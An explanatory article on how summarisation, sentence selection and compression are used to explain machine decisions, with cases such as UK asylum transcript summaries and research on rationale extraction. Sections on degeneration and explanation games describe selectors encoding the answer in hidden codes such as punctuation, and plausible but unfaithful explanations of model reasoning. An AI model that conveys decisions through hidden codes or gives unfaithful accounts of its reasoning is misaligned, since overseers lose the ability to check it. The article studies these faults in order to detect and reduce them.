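# Summarisation and sentence compression in explanations of machine decisions

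## From a long record to a short explanation

Summarisation produces a shorter text that keeps the important content of a longer one. Sentence compression does the same to a single sentence, usually by deleting words or phrases while keeping the sentence grammatical. Developers now use both to explain decisions that computer systems make or help people make, because the grounds for such a decision often run to more text than anyone will read. The long text, called the source record, may be the evidence in a case file, a log of an automated agent's actions, or a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. The explanation is the short text people read to learn the reasons for the decision.

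Asylum casework in the United Kingdom shows why there is pressure to shorten long records. Officials decide claims using transcripts of interviews with applicants, which can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The department built a tool that uses a large language model to summarise these transcripts. In pilots during 2024, officials who had the summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. Technical specialists read every summary before officials saw it and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or missing information. The evaluation found no effect on the quality of decisions, but the pilot could hardly test the effect of faulty summaries because the specialists had already removed them.

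The tool went into full use in April 2026. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing critical of the scheme, object that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews and that caseworkers have no duty to check a summary against the original. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister, Alex Norris, stressed that the summary is only an aid and that officials must read all the evidence specific to the claim. These accounts can both be true, since an official could read the whole file without comparing it with the summary. But an official who read all 50 pages with full attention would save little time, so some of the 23 minutes saved probably comes from reading the transcript faster or less closely.

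The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* summarises the submissions in a dispute and drafts an award for a human arbitrator. Unlike the asylum tool, it includes a step in which the parties review and confirm the summaries of their own claims. The people most likely to notice a missing fact therefore see the text while someone can still correct it.

In other settings the machine also makes the decision. ProPublica described a program that an employee of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, wrote to flag Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. According to the version of the report in Truthout, he thought it impossible to review 90,000 contracts manually. The program truncated each contract before the decision, sending a language model only the first 10,000 characters. The employee acknowledged that this caused errors and said that the department's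 staff later corrected them.

### Three ways to shorten a text

A system can shorten a record by copying some of its sentences, deleting words within a sentence, or writing new sentences. Copying produces an extractive summary, whose text is a subset of the input, as the survey *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (2020) notes. Writing new sentences produces an abstractive summary. Some systems combine extractive and abstractive summarisation.

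Suppose that an insurer's model refuses a claim, and that the file holds this invented passage of 50 words:

> The claim concerns water damage to a kitchen floor. The policyholder, a retired teacher, reported the damage on 14 March, nine days after she noticed it. The policy requires a report within seven days unless the policyholder is in hospital. She was in hospital from 6 to 12 March.

| Operation | Result | Words | Compression ratio |
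|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting sentences | The policyholder, a retired teacher, reported the damage on 14 March, nine days after she noticed it. The policy requires a report within seven days, except where the policyholder is in hospital. | 32 | 0.64 |
| Compressing the selected sentences | The policyholder reported the damage nine days after she noticed it. The policy requires a report within seven days. | 19 | 0.38 |
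| Rewriting in new words | She reported the damage two days too late. | 8 | 0.16 |

The selected sentences leave out the hospital stay but keep the exception, so a careful reader can ask whether it applied. Compression harmlessly removes "a retired teacher", but it also removes the exception, which may decide the case. The result is good English but misstates the policy. The rewritten version reads most smoothly, but its "two days" appears nowhere in the passage (the writer subtracted seven from nine), and the hospital stay probably overturns its judgement of "too late".

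The compression ratio is the length of the short text divided by the length of the source record. Some writers quote the inverse, so 0.1 becomes "ten to one". Ratios near 0.1 are common. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) uses reports from the American site PolitiFact, which average 904 words, and the fact-checkers' own closing justifications, which average 89. *MEMENTO* (2026), which condenses a language model's reasoning trace block by block, aims for summaries about 10 per cent as long as each block, with a ceiling of 20 per cent.

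Two texts of similar length can differ widely in what they keep. Atanasova and colleagues trained one model to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the full reports, another from about four sentences copied out of each report, and a third from the fact-checkers' justifications. On a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over six possible verdicts, the full reports gave a score of 0.313, the copied sentences 0.300 and the justifications 0.443. The researchers took the small drop between the first two as a sign that the copied sentences omit information needed to predict the verdict, but it is weak evidence on its own. The justifications scored much higher partly because the person who wrote each one already knew the verdict and was arguing for it.

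### Evidence and process

An explanation may describe the evidence that supports a decision or the process by which the model reached it, and readers easily confuse the two. In one design that Atanasova and colleagues tested, one model learned to pick out sentences resembling a human justification, while a second model, trained separately, predicted the verdict. The chosen sentences may give a reader good grounds for accepting the verdict, but they contain no information about how the second model reached it, because the first model receives nothing from the second.

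*Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the director of *Interstellar* was born in 1960. A summarising system outputs that the director is Christopher Nolan, born in 1970. A system that works in steps identifies the film, then its director, then his date of birth, compares 1970 with 1960 and concludes that the claim is false. The summary includes the decisive fact but none of the steps a system might have taken to get from it to a verdict.

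An explanation can give correct evidence for a result without describing how the machine reached it, as a mathematical case from May 2026 shows. An internal model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) published the proof and, separately, an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, wrote a shorter, simplified proof for human readers. The model's argument relied on an infinite tower of number systems built in steps of degree three, and had to control many prime numbers at once. The mathematicians used steps of degree two and a single prime. Will Sawin had the idea of using a single prime after reading the model's proof. They could not tell why the model used degree three, though one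 line of its chain of thought mentions possible "nuisances" with the alternative. The short proof is sound evidence for the theorem and easier to follow, but anyone who took it for a record of how the model worked would be wrong about both the degree of the steps and the number of primes.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a related distinction between validity, whether the steps of a trace are correct and consistent, and faithfulness, whether the trace reflects what the model relied on. How much the process matters depends on what the reader wants to do. A mathematician who can check a proof doesn't need to know how anyone found it. The policyholder whose claim the insurer refused may well need to know how the model reached its decision, since it could have used a ground that the law forbids, and a plausible argument from the policy wording would not reveal that. Anyone trying to predict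 how the model will treat the next claim may well need to know this too.

### How facts drop out along the way

An account of the process goes through several stages, and the first loss comes between the model's computation and its reasoning trace. The computation is arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and the model need not put all of it into words. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati cite evidence in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that traces do not faithfully represent the computation, and that a trace can lead to a correct answer without meaning anything to a human reader. Traces can still be informative. In the chain of thought behind the Erdős result, Alon and colleagues found a passage proposing number fields as a source of counterexamples, the approach the proof went on to use.

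Condensing the trace removes more facts. Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the trace. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. Many found the traces too long, repetitive and badly organised, and they asked for shorter formats that highlight assumptions and turning points. The sample is narrow, but the complaint is easy to believe. The researchers also warn that summarising or hiding steps removes context that readers need to verify the reasoning. Their tool displays the trace as a diagram and shows the original text on demand.

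The last loss of information occurs between the summary and what the reader takes from it. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, treat an explanation as a short message to a layperson, which succeeds if the layperson can work out the model's decision from the message alone. An explainer and a layperson trained together could pass this test by developing a private code, with some innocuous word standing for "yes", that conveys the decision but none of the reasons for it. To prevent this, Treviso and Martins barred very common words from the messages and, during training, hid the model's decision from the explainer most of the time. With human readers, Warren (2026) found in *Show me the evidence* that people checking an AI verdict consulted the underlying evidence less often when they had an explanation in ordinary language.

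These losses compound. If each of the three steps kept 90 per cent of the important facts, and the losses were independent, about 73 per cent would reach the reader. A later step cannot restore what an earlier one dropped. If the trace misrepresents the computation, even a perfect summary of the trace will repeat the error, and comparing the two will not reveal it.

Each step of shortening may introduce inventions, distortions or omissions. An invented claim, or confabulation, has no basis in the thing being explained. For example, a summary of the insurance file might mention earlier late reports when the file contains none. A distorted claim has a basis but misstates it, as the compressed version of the policy rule does. An omission leaves something out, as all three short versions do with the hospital stay. *MEMENTO* instructs its summariser not to drop facts needed later, invent facts,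 or paraphrase so heavily that conclusions become ambiguous. It also forbids correcting mistakes. That rule would matter a good deal in an explanation, because a summary that silently corrects a faulty step gives the reader a better argument than the model produced.

Omissions are the hardest of these errors to catch. A checker can search the record for an invented claim and fail to find it, but finding a missing fact means reading the record itself. Alsherif and Deen attribute the danger of omission in the asylum tool to its generation of new text, but a tool that only copied sentences would also leave out most of the transcript. Generating new text adds the risk of distortion and invention. The Home Office counted inaccurate and incomplete summaries together in its 9 per cent, so the figure does not show which fault was more common. The omissions that matter are those of material facts,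 whose absence would change what a reader concludes or does.

### Faithful, complete and convincing

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the decision. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers also use the word for agreement between an output and user-supplied text, and that many confuse the two meanings. A summary can agree with every line of its source record and still misstate the model's reasons. Completeness is how fully an explanation covers the factors that mattered to the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds, whether or not it matches the computation.

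Suppose the insurer's model gave most weight to the policyholder's postcode and a little to her late report. The explanation "She reported the damage late" sounds convincing and is partly faithful, since it names a real factor, but it leaves out the main one. "Her postcode counted against her" is more faithful, though most readers would think it a poor reason to refuse a claim about a kitchen floor. "The photographs looked staged" might persuade more people than either, even though it matches nothing in the model's computation.

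Explanations of that last kind can arise without any intent to deceive. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes how this can happen when a developer trains a text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce similar text, with no guarantee that it reflects the model's reasoning. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about language models that explain their own answers, and hypothesises that training on human feedback may work against faithfulness. This is consistent with the fact that people rating an explanation can judge how it reads but can't see the computation behind it.

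Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that explanations are by nature simplified approximations of a model's workings, so some shortfall is unavoidable. The word "comprehensive" tends to hide this, because people use it to mean both complete and easy to understand. The prompt for the veterans' contracts, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, required "comprehensive few-sentence descriptions" of documents that could run far past the 10,000 characters the model received. A few sentences can be easy to understand, but they cannot completely describe a long contract, especially when the model has seen only its opening pages. Eldifrawi and colleagues list both completeness and parsimony, a preference for short justifications, among the properties researchers want, but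 more of one generally means less of the other.

Of the 26 officials who answered the survey after the first phase of the asylum pilot, 77 per cent felt that the summary helped them to understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent felt that it gave them the right amount of information. Some of those interviewed later noted that the summary did not show where in the transcript its statements came from. The designers had left out such references to keep the pilot technically simple. Page numbers add almost nothing to the length of a summary and let an official who doubts a sentence check the passage behind it, but they don't help an official find relevant passages that the summary omits.

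## Selecting the sentences that carry a decision

An explanation made of copied sentences cannot misquote the source record, so its value depends on which sentences the system picks. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers built selection systems around several tests. In some, a model had to reach its decision from the selected text alone. In others, the selected text had to lead to the same decision as the full record, or resemble a person's explanation. The neural networks were small, and few developers would build the systems the same way now. But a developer who asks a large language model for the key passages in a file still has to decide what makes a passage "key", and the older experiments give a good idea of where each test fails.

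### Deciding from the selected words alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two parts. A selector reads the whole input and marks each word as kept or dropped. A predictor then receives only the kept words, which form the rationale, and makes the decision from them. This arrangement, called select-then-predict, guarantees that the predictor did not use the dropped words, which an explanation written after the decision can't do.

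Nobody tells the selector which words are the right ones. The training data consist of texts and correct answers, such as reviews and their star ratings, and training looks for selections with a low cost:

> cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between keeping and dropping)

The squared error is small when the predictor can recover the rating from the kept words. The penalty λ₁ applies to each kept word, and λ₂ applies each time the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words. Keeping six consecutive words from the middle of a review adds λ₂ twice, while keeping six isolated words adds it twelve times. In the main experiment the researchers set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the total penalty for the isolated words would be three times that for the phrase.

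Standard training methods adjust a network in small steps, which doesn't work directly when each word is either kept or dropped. The selector therefore gives each word a probability of being kept. During training, the program samples selections, calculates the loss for each and shifts the probabilities towards those with lower loss.

The main test used about 1.5 million beer reviews, in which drinkers rate appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. For roughly 1,000 of these reviews, annotators had marked which sentences were about which aspect. When the system selected 14 per cent of the words to explain the appearance rating, 96 per cent of those words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 81 per cent for a system that picked words by attention, the weight a network gives each word, and 38 per cent for a simpler classifier. The main system's figure for palate was lower,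 at 80 per cent.

The system usually found the right part of the review, but it is less clear whether it found the reasons for the rating, because any word from a sentence about appearance counted as correct, even "the". The researchers also had to filter the training data because people who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others, so a selector could otherwise have explained a rating for smell with words about taste.

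A smaller experiment gave some evidence that selection can improve a decision as well as explain it. Lei and colleagues used the method to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Searching with about 12 per cent of a question's words worked slightly better than searching with the whole body (54.6 against 53.0 on a standard retrieval score). Searching with the users' own titles for their questions worked better than either, at 60.0.

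### Setting the share of text to keep

A charge per word gives a developer only loose control over length, since the same charge may produce long rationales in one collection of documents and very short ones in another. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, let the developer set the share of text directly. Their selector works on whole sentences. Its training objective comes from the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping what matters for a given purpose. In its general form, the method looks for a compressed version Z of an input X that minimises

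> I(X, Z) − β × I(Z, Y)

where Y is the correct answer and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A good Z reveals little about the input as a whole but a lot about the answer, and a larger β puts more weight on the answer.

Mutual information is hard to calculate for real text, so Paranjape and colleagues derived a bound that a computer can minimise instead:

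> L = E( −log q(y | selected sentences) ) + β × Σⱼ KL( pⱼ ‖ π )

The part before the plus sign is the prediction loss, where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer y after receiving only the selected sentences. The loss is zero when q is 1 and grows as q falls, and E is the average over the selections that the selector might draw. The part after the plus sign is the penalty for length. The selector keeps sentence j with probability pⱼ, and π is the share of sentences that the developer wants to keep, say 0.2. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far pⱼ is from π, and the formula sums this over all sentences. In this version β weights the penalty, so a larger value favours shorter selections.

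The penalty is zero when the selector gives every sentence the same probability π, whatever the sentence contains, and it rises as a sentence's probability moves above or below π. With π at 0.2 and β at 1, keeping a sentence with certainty adds a penalty of 1.61, and dropping it with certainty adds 0.22. Keeping a sentence therefore reduces the total loss only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than the difference, 1.39, which means making the correct answer at least four times as probable. With π at 0.4, one and a half times would be enough. At 0.5, the two penalties are equal, so the researchers keep π below 0.5.

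This gave good control over length. On a set of yes/no questions, with the target π set at 20 per cent, the method kept 22 per cent of the sentences on average, while a version that only penalised going over the target kept 4 per cent. The effect on accuracy, measured by the F1 scores below (out of 100), was mixed.

| Task | Share to keep | Whole text | Sentences the system selected | Passages people marked |
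|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against Wikipedia | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| Classifying film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Yes/no questions | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Findings of medical trials | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

On every task, a model that received only the passages people had marked did better than one that received the whole text. The marked passages were evidently enough, and the rest of the text hurt performance. The system's own selections did worse than the whole text every time, so they must have left out something useful. The comparison slightly favours the human selections, because a person had already found the right passages, and a working system would not have that help. Supplying human markings for a quarter of the training examples closed most of the gap on the Wikipedia task, where the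 score rose to 88.8, and on reading comprehension, where it rose to 66.4.

The remaining errors were often easy to understand from the rationale. One reviewer disliked *Babe: Pig in the City* but began by praising the first *Babe* film and mentioning the sequel's good notices. The system relied on those sentences and classified the review as positive. Anyone who read the selected sentences could see that some of the praise was for a different film. Select-then-predict is most useful in cases like this, where readers can spot a bad decision from the rationale because the decision was based on it.

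### Summaries that lead to the same decision

A select-then-predict system has to be built that way from the start, but many organisations already have a model that reads the full record and want to explain its decisions without replacing it. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, start with such a model and search the record for a few sentences from which the model produces the same output. They contrast this with ordinary summarisation, which picks out what is prominent in a text regardless of why someone is reading it. If a doctor wants to judge a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer, a general summary of the medical notes may include a knee injury, while a summary of every sentence that mentions the pancreas may leave out that the patient smokes.

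DecSum gives each candidate summary a loss with three weighted parts. One part, decision faithfulness, is the logarithm of the gap between the model's output for the summary and its output for the full text. Because of the logarithm, halving the gap lowers the loss by the same amount whether the gap is large or tiny, so the search still favours summaries that narrow an already small gap.

Decision representativeness is how well a summary reflects the range of opinion in the record. DecSum runs the model on each sentence separately, then compares the spread of predictions in the summary with the spread in the full text. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of shifting needed to turn one spread into the other. A summary that included only the enthusiastic sentences from mixed reviews would score poorly.

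The textual non-redundancy term penalises repetition. For each sentence in the summary, DecSum finds the other sentence most similar to it in meaning and adds that similarity to the loss.

Trying every possible set of sentences would take far too long, so DecSum uses a greedy search. It builds the summary one sentence at a time, and at each step except the first it adds the sentence that gives the lowest loss. It chooses the first sentence by representativeness alone, because otherwise the search could stall on a single sentence that happened to match the overall prediction. In practice, the program keeps the four best partial summaries at each step, a method known as beam search. Even so, the search took three days for 3,623 restaurants.

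The model used the text of a restaurant's first ten Yelp reviews to predict its average rating after 50 reviews. Those ten reviews averaged 1,621 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the summaries were cut off at around 50 tokens. Hsu and Tan compared DecSum with PreSumm, an ordinary extractive summariser, with randomly chosen sentences, and with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's output. They then showed people summaries for pairs of restaurants and asked which would have the higher rating later.

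| Sentences chosen by | Mean squared error against the full-text prediction | Pairs the model got right | Pairs people got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecSum | 0.0005 | 85.5% | 54.7% |
| PreSumm | 0.339 | 66.0% | 49.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.436 | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Chance (random sentences) | 0.356 | 58.0% | 50.7% |

DecSum's summaries typically changed the model's predicted rating by about 0.02 stars, compared with 0.58 for PreSumm and 0.66 for integrated gradients. The comparison favours DecSum because it searches for sentences that minimise this change, using the same model that later measures it, whereas PreSumm doesn't use the model at all. Integrated gradients does use the model, ranking sentences by their estimated influence, yet its summaries reproduced the prediction less well than random sentences did. Hsu and Tan found that it tended to avoid neutral sentences. Strongly worded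 sentences may well have influenced the model most, but a summary made only of those omits the lukewarm remarks that moderated the full-text prediction.

The human task was hard because both restaurants in a pair had the same average rating over their first ten reviews, although their later ratings differed by at least one star. People did better than chance with DecSum's summaries but not with the other summaries. However, the advantage over random sentences was only four percentage points, and with about 600 guesses for each method, a difference of that size could easily be luck. The study did not include a comparison with people who read all ten reviews, because participants in the pilot studies found the full text overwhelming. The model was right 85.5 per cent of the time with the same DecSum summaries, exactly as often as with the full text. So the summaries contained the information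 the model needed, but people could not make much use of it.

Hsu and Tan say that they are concerned only with whether the selected sentences lead to the same result, not with whether the model actually used them. "Decision faithfulness" therefore differs from faithfulness in the usual sense. Suppose the model predicts 3.9 stars for a restaurant mainly because six of the ten reviewers complained about slow service. The search may find one sentence about excellent pastry and another about parking that together also produce 3.9. The summary would score almost perfectly, but a manager who relied on it would look into the parking instead of the slow service.

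The method also depends on the model making sensible predictions from fragments. Only one of the three kinds of model that Hsu and Tan tried did so. Another, trained on full sets of reviews, predicted ratings above 15 stars for some single sentences, although the maximum rating was five.

*SumExp* (Hristova and Khan, 2021) presents a similar method more explicitly as a way to explain models. It describes the method's output as a short summary of the information that led the model to its prediction, and evaluates it for fidelity, stability and comprehensibility on three public datasets. However, fidelity here means that the summary produces a similar prediction. This is the same kind of test as DecSum's, and it can't support the stronger claim that the information in the summary led the model to its prediction.

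### Sentences that resemble a human justification

Fact-checking offers a standard that doesn't depend on a model's output. Atanasova and colleagues used journalists' closing justifications as a target to imitate. Their data came from LIAR-PLUS, a collection of 12,836 statements checked by PolitiFact. Its reports average 39 sentences and its justifications four. The collection's compilers had removed sentences that explicitly stated the verdict.

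Journalists write their justifications from scratch, so a system that only copies sentences cannot reproduce them. The researchers searched each report for the four sentences that best matched the justification, and trained a model to find those sentences. They measured the match with ROUGE-2, a score out of 100 based on the two-word sequences that two texts share. The best-matching sentences averaged 22.2, compared with 13.5 for the model's selections and 7.0 for the first four sentences of a report.

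They also trained a joint model to select sentences and predict the verdict together. The two tasks had separate outputs but exchanged information through shared layers in the middle of the network. Verdict prediction improved a little, from 0.313 to 0.323 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the selected sentences matched the justifications slightly less well than before, with a ROUGE-2 score of 12.9.

Human readers nevertheless preferred the joint model's selections to those of the model trained only to imitate, even though the joint model's had the lower ROUGE score. Three annotators ranked explanations of 40 claims, with 1 as the best rank. For coverage of the important points, the journalists' justifications averaged 1.48, the joint model's selections 1.68 and the imitation-only model's 1.89. In a separate exercise, pairs of annotators tried to tell from an explanation alone whether the claim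 was true. Both got it right for 40 per cent of the justifications, 30 per cent of the joint model's selections and 24 per cent of the imitation-only model's. For a quarter of the imitation-only model's selections, both annotators agreed that they had too little information to judge. Agreement among the annotators was poor, at 0.26 for coverage on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the exact order may not be reliable, although the joint model's selections did better than the imitation-only model's in both exercises.

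For example, Marco Rubio claimed that more than half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had ended in default. The model trained to imitate justifications chose sentences that mostly repeated Rubio's words. The joint model included a sentence from the report saying that 699,924 of the trial modifications, slightly more than half, had been cancelled. That sentence gives a reader some way to judge the claim, but its wording was less similar to the justification, which quoted Rubio at length.

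The same thing probably explains the slight drop in verdict accuracy, mentioned earlier, when a classifier received four copied sentences instead of the whole report. Those four matched the justification about as closely as copied sentences could. But a justification often restates the claim, so a sentence that repeats the claim can match the justification well and add nothing. Joint training reduced the problem but did not make the explanations faithful, because the part of the model that predicted the verdict still read the whole report and could have relied on any of the sentences left out.

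### When the choice of words gives away the answer

Select-then-predict may not avoid that objection. Its predictor sees only the selected words, but its selector reads the whole input and can encode other information in its choice of words. Suppose an insurer's selector learned during training to keep the word "kitchen" from files with a favoured postcode and the word "floor" from the others. The predictor could then approve or refuse claims according to postcode without seeing the postcode. The rationale would be short and the decision would depend on it, but someone reading "floor" would not learn why the insurer had refused the claim.

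Researchers call this degeneration. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple version in which the selector keeps the first word of a text for one answer and the last word for the other. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a comma stands for one answer and a full stop for the other. The training objective does not discourage such a code, because it is accurate and takes up very little text.

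Yu and colleagues produced the fault in an experiment with beer reviews, using a selector that received the answer predicted from the full text and kept about eight words. The predictor was right 87.0 per cent of the time using only those words, almost the same as with the whole text (87.1). They then trained a separate classifier on the words the selector had rejected, and it was right 85.8 per cent of the time, so almost all the evidence was still there. When they instead removed a similar number of words at random, accuracy on the rest was lower, at 83.1 per cent, which suggests that the selected words held less evidence than a random handful.

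They added a third model during training, which tried to predict the answer from the discarded words, and penalised the selector when this model succeeded. Accuracy on the discarded words fell to 73.6 per cent, while accuracy on the selected words dropped slightly, to 85.3. This was a real improvement, but 73.6 is still far above the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing, so a good deal of evidence remained outside the rationale.

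The problem barely shows in overall accuracy. *FR* (2022) reports an experiment in which the researchers deliberately skewed a selector to cause degeneration. As they increased the skew, accuracy fell only from 87.2 to 84.1 per cent, while the overlap between the selected words and those that people had marked fell from 43.9 to 10.8 out of 100.

The fault can also arise from clean data, without any deliberate skew. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace it to the early stages of training. Full stops are no more common in favourable reviews than in unfavourable ones, but if the selector happens to pick them slightly more often from favourable reviews, they become associated with a favourable rating among the selected fragments. The predictor learns this association, which rewards the selector for picking full stops, so it picks still more of them.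 In one of their examples, a single full stop is the entire rationale for a favourable rating of a beer's appearance.

To show how readily a predictor learns such associations, the researchers trained one on a random 10 per cent of each text. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. Part of the 95 per cent is probably memorisation, because the first predictor did much less well on new texts. Their test for hidden codes provides stronger evidence. They trained an extra selector to search unfavourable reviews for fragments that the predictor would classify as favourable. For example, if the predictor treats a full stop as favourable, the selector can pick a full stop from an unfavourable review. The search succeeded very often against ordinary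 select-then-predict systems.

Liu and colleagues then used those fragments in training, so that the predictor learned to treat them as uninformative. Afterwards the search succeeded only about half the time, no better than guessing. When about 10 per cent of the text was selected for ratings of appearance, overlap with the words people had marked rose from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100. The improvement is worthwhile, but overlap with human markings is only a rough guide, because a model may base a decision on good evidence that people did not mark.

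In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that training the selector and predictor together allows a selection to encode the prediction. Their check, EVAL-X, uses a predictor that has learned to handle any subset of the input, so it has not learned a code shared with the selector. In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) derive the exact conditions under which a selection cannot leak extra information. They prove that their own method meets these conditions and report that earlier methods did not.

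More capable networks may make the problem worse. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) points out that a powerful selector and predictor can more easily develop a common code. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which pre-trained language models gave poor rationales in this role.

Even without a hidden code, a model may accept evidence that a person would find insufficient. In one case from *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022), the researchers deleted a modifier attached to a number in a piece of evidence. Human annotators said the remaining evidence was no longer enough to support the claim, but two of the models still treated it as sufficient. A selector judged by such a model could drop the modifier without penalty.

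### Selection by large language models

A developer today would more likely give the whole record to a large language model and ask for the passages that matter. This needs no specially trained selector, and the model can rewrite passages as well as copy them. But it loses the guarantee that made select-then-predict attractive, which is that the prediction depends only on the selected passages. A model that has read the whole record may have relied on any part of it.

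*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which information 13 models included in summaries of controlled length, using four datasets. The models' choices matched human judgements of importance only weakly. This mismatch matters less if the task specifies what the summary is for, as it does in recent work on financial documents.

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a language model condenses a company document to exactly 20 bullet points. One version of the prompt contains only an instruction to list the 20 most material facts. Another explains that a second model will make an investment judgement (bear, neutral or bull) from the bullets alone, and instructs the summariser to preserve the direction and confidence of the decision that the full document would support. DecSum has the same aim, but it runs the decision model on each candidate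 summary and measures how far the result differs from the decision based on the full text. A model following the prompt must judge what decision the full text supports. If it misjudges, it may choose 20 accurate facts that favour the wrong conclusion. Instructing it to preserve confidence as well as direction should help, since a summary of a finely balanced document then needs facts from both sides.

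The two-model arrangement restores part of the older guarantee, because the second model can use only what the bullets contain. But the summariser, like the selector, has read everything, and it can pass on an answer through a one-sided choice of true facts, without relying on commas and full stops. In the insurance case, the first model could include the nine-day delay and the seven-day limit but leave out the hospital stay. The second model would then wrongly refuse the claim, even though its rationale gave exactly the reasons it used.

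Some systems reintroduce explicit selection after generation. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) describes a system in which a language model generates text and a separate procedure then chooses sentences from it, favouring a set that is both good and varied. In the paper's example, a news story about a legal dispute, a summary written in one go by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, devoted much of its length to compensation and privacy rights. The selected sentences covered the unlawful interception of communications, an order to destroy material and an allegation of kidnapping and torture. The ROUGE score against the reference summary rose from 25.7 to 41.9. This is a single example, but it illustrates the sensible concern that one draft is only one sample of what a model might have written and may omit an important fact by chance.

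None of this shows whether the model used the facts it cites, a question Hsu and Tan set aside. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this directly for one kind of explanation. Small open models chose among several candidates based on short profiles, then named something missing from the profile of a candidate they had rejected. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B, asked about film directors' deaths, rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death and asked again, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length made no difference.

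Over 387 such cases with three models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an unrelated sentence. The odds ratio was 3.6, with a wide margin of error (1.5 to 8.3). The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original three chose among six candidates instead of four. In the six-candidate test, even an unrelated sentence affected the choice more when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate the model had named than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. So a stated reason sometimes does affect the choice, but the evidence is inconsistent and comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

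Rastogi also found that about 32 per cent of the specific rejections listed a fact as missing when it was in the profile. Anyone with the profile can catch this error in seconds. Testing whether a true statement affected the choice meant editing the text and rerunning the model several times for each case.

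## Shortening and rewriting the selected text

The selected sentences often contain details that the reader doesn't need, and they may not fit together because they come from different parts of the record. Developers therefore shorten or rewrite them. The earliest systems could only delete words, so every word of the output came from the record. Even so, deleting a few words can misstate a rule, as the insurance example showed.

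### Searching for the best short sentence

If a system may delete any of the words in a 20-word sentence, it has about a million possible results to choose from. Most are nonsense, so the system needs a way to score them. Kevin Knight and Daniel Marcu, in *Statistics-Based Summarization* (2000), took theirs from the noisy-channel model, which engineers use to recover a message from a garbled signal. They treated the long sentence as a short one to which somebody had added inessential words, and looked for the short sentence most likely to lie behind it. By Bayes' rule, this is the one that maximises

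> P(short) × P(long | short)

P(short) is the probability of the short sentence as a piece of English, so it tends to be higher for grammatical sentences. P(long | short) is the probability that someone expanding the short sentence would produce the long one. The system learned typical expansions by comparing sentences from news articles about computer products with sentences from the articles' abstracts.

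Neither probability depends on whether the short sentence is still true. Suppose the system has to shorten the insurer's rule, which requires a report within seven days unless the policyholder is in hospital. Every extra word makes a sentence less probable, so the rule without its exception might be a million times as probable as the full rule. The chance that someone would expand the short rule by adding exactly this exception might be 1 in 100,000, and the chance that someone would leave the full rule unchanged might be 0.9. With these invented figures, the relative scores are 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 for the short rule and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the full rule, so the system drops the exception.

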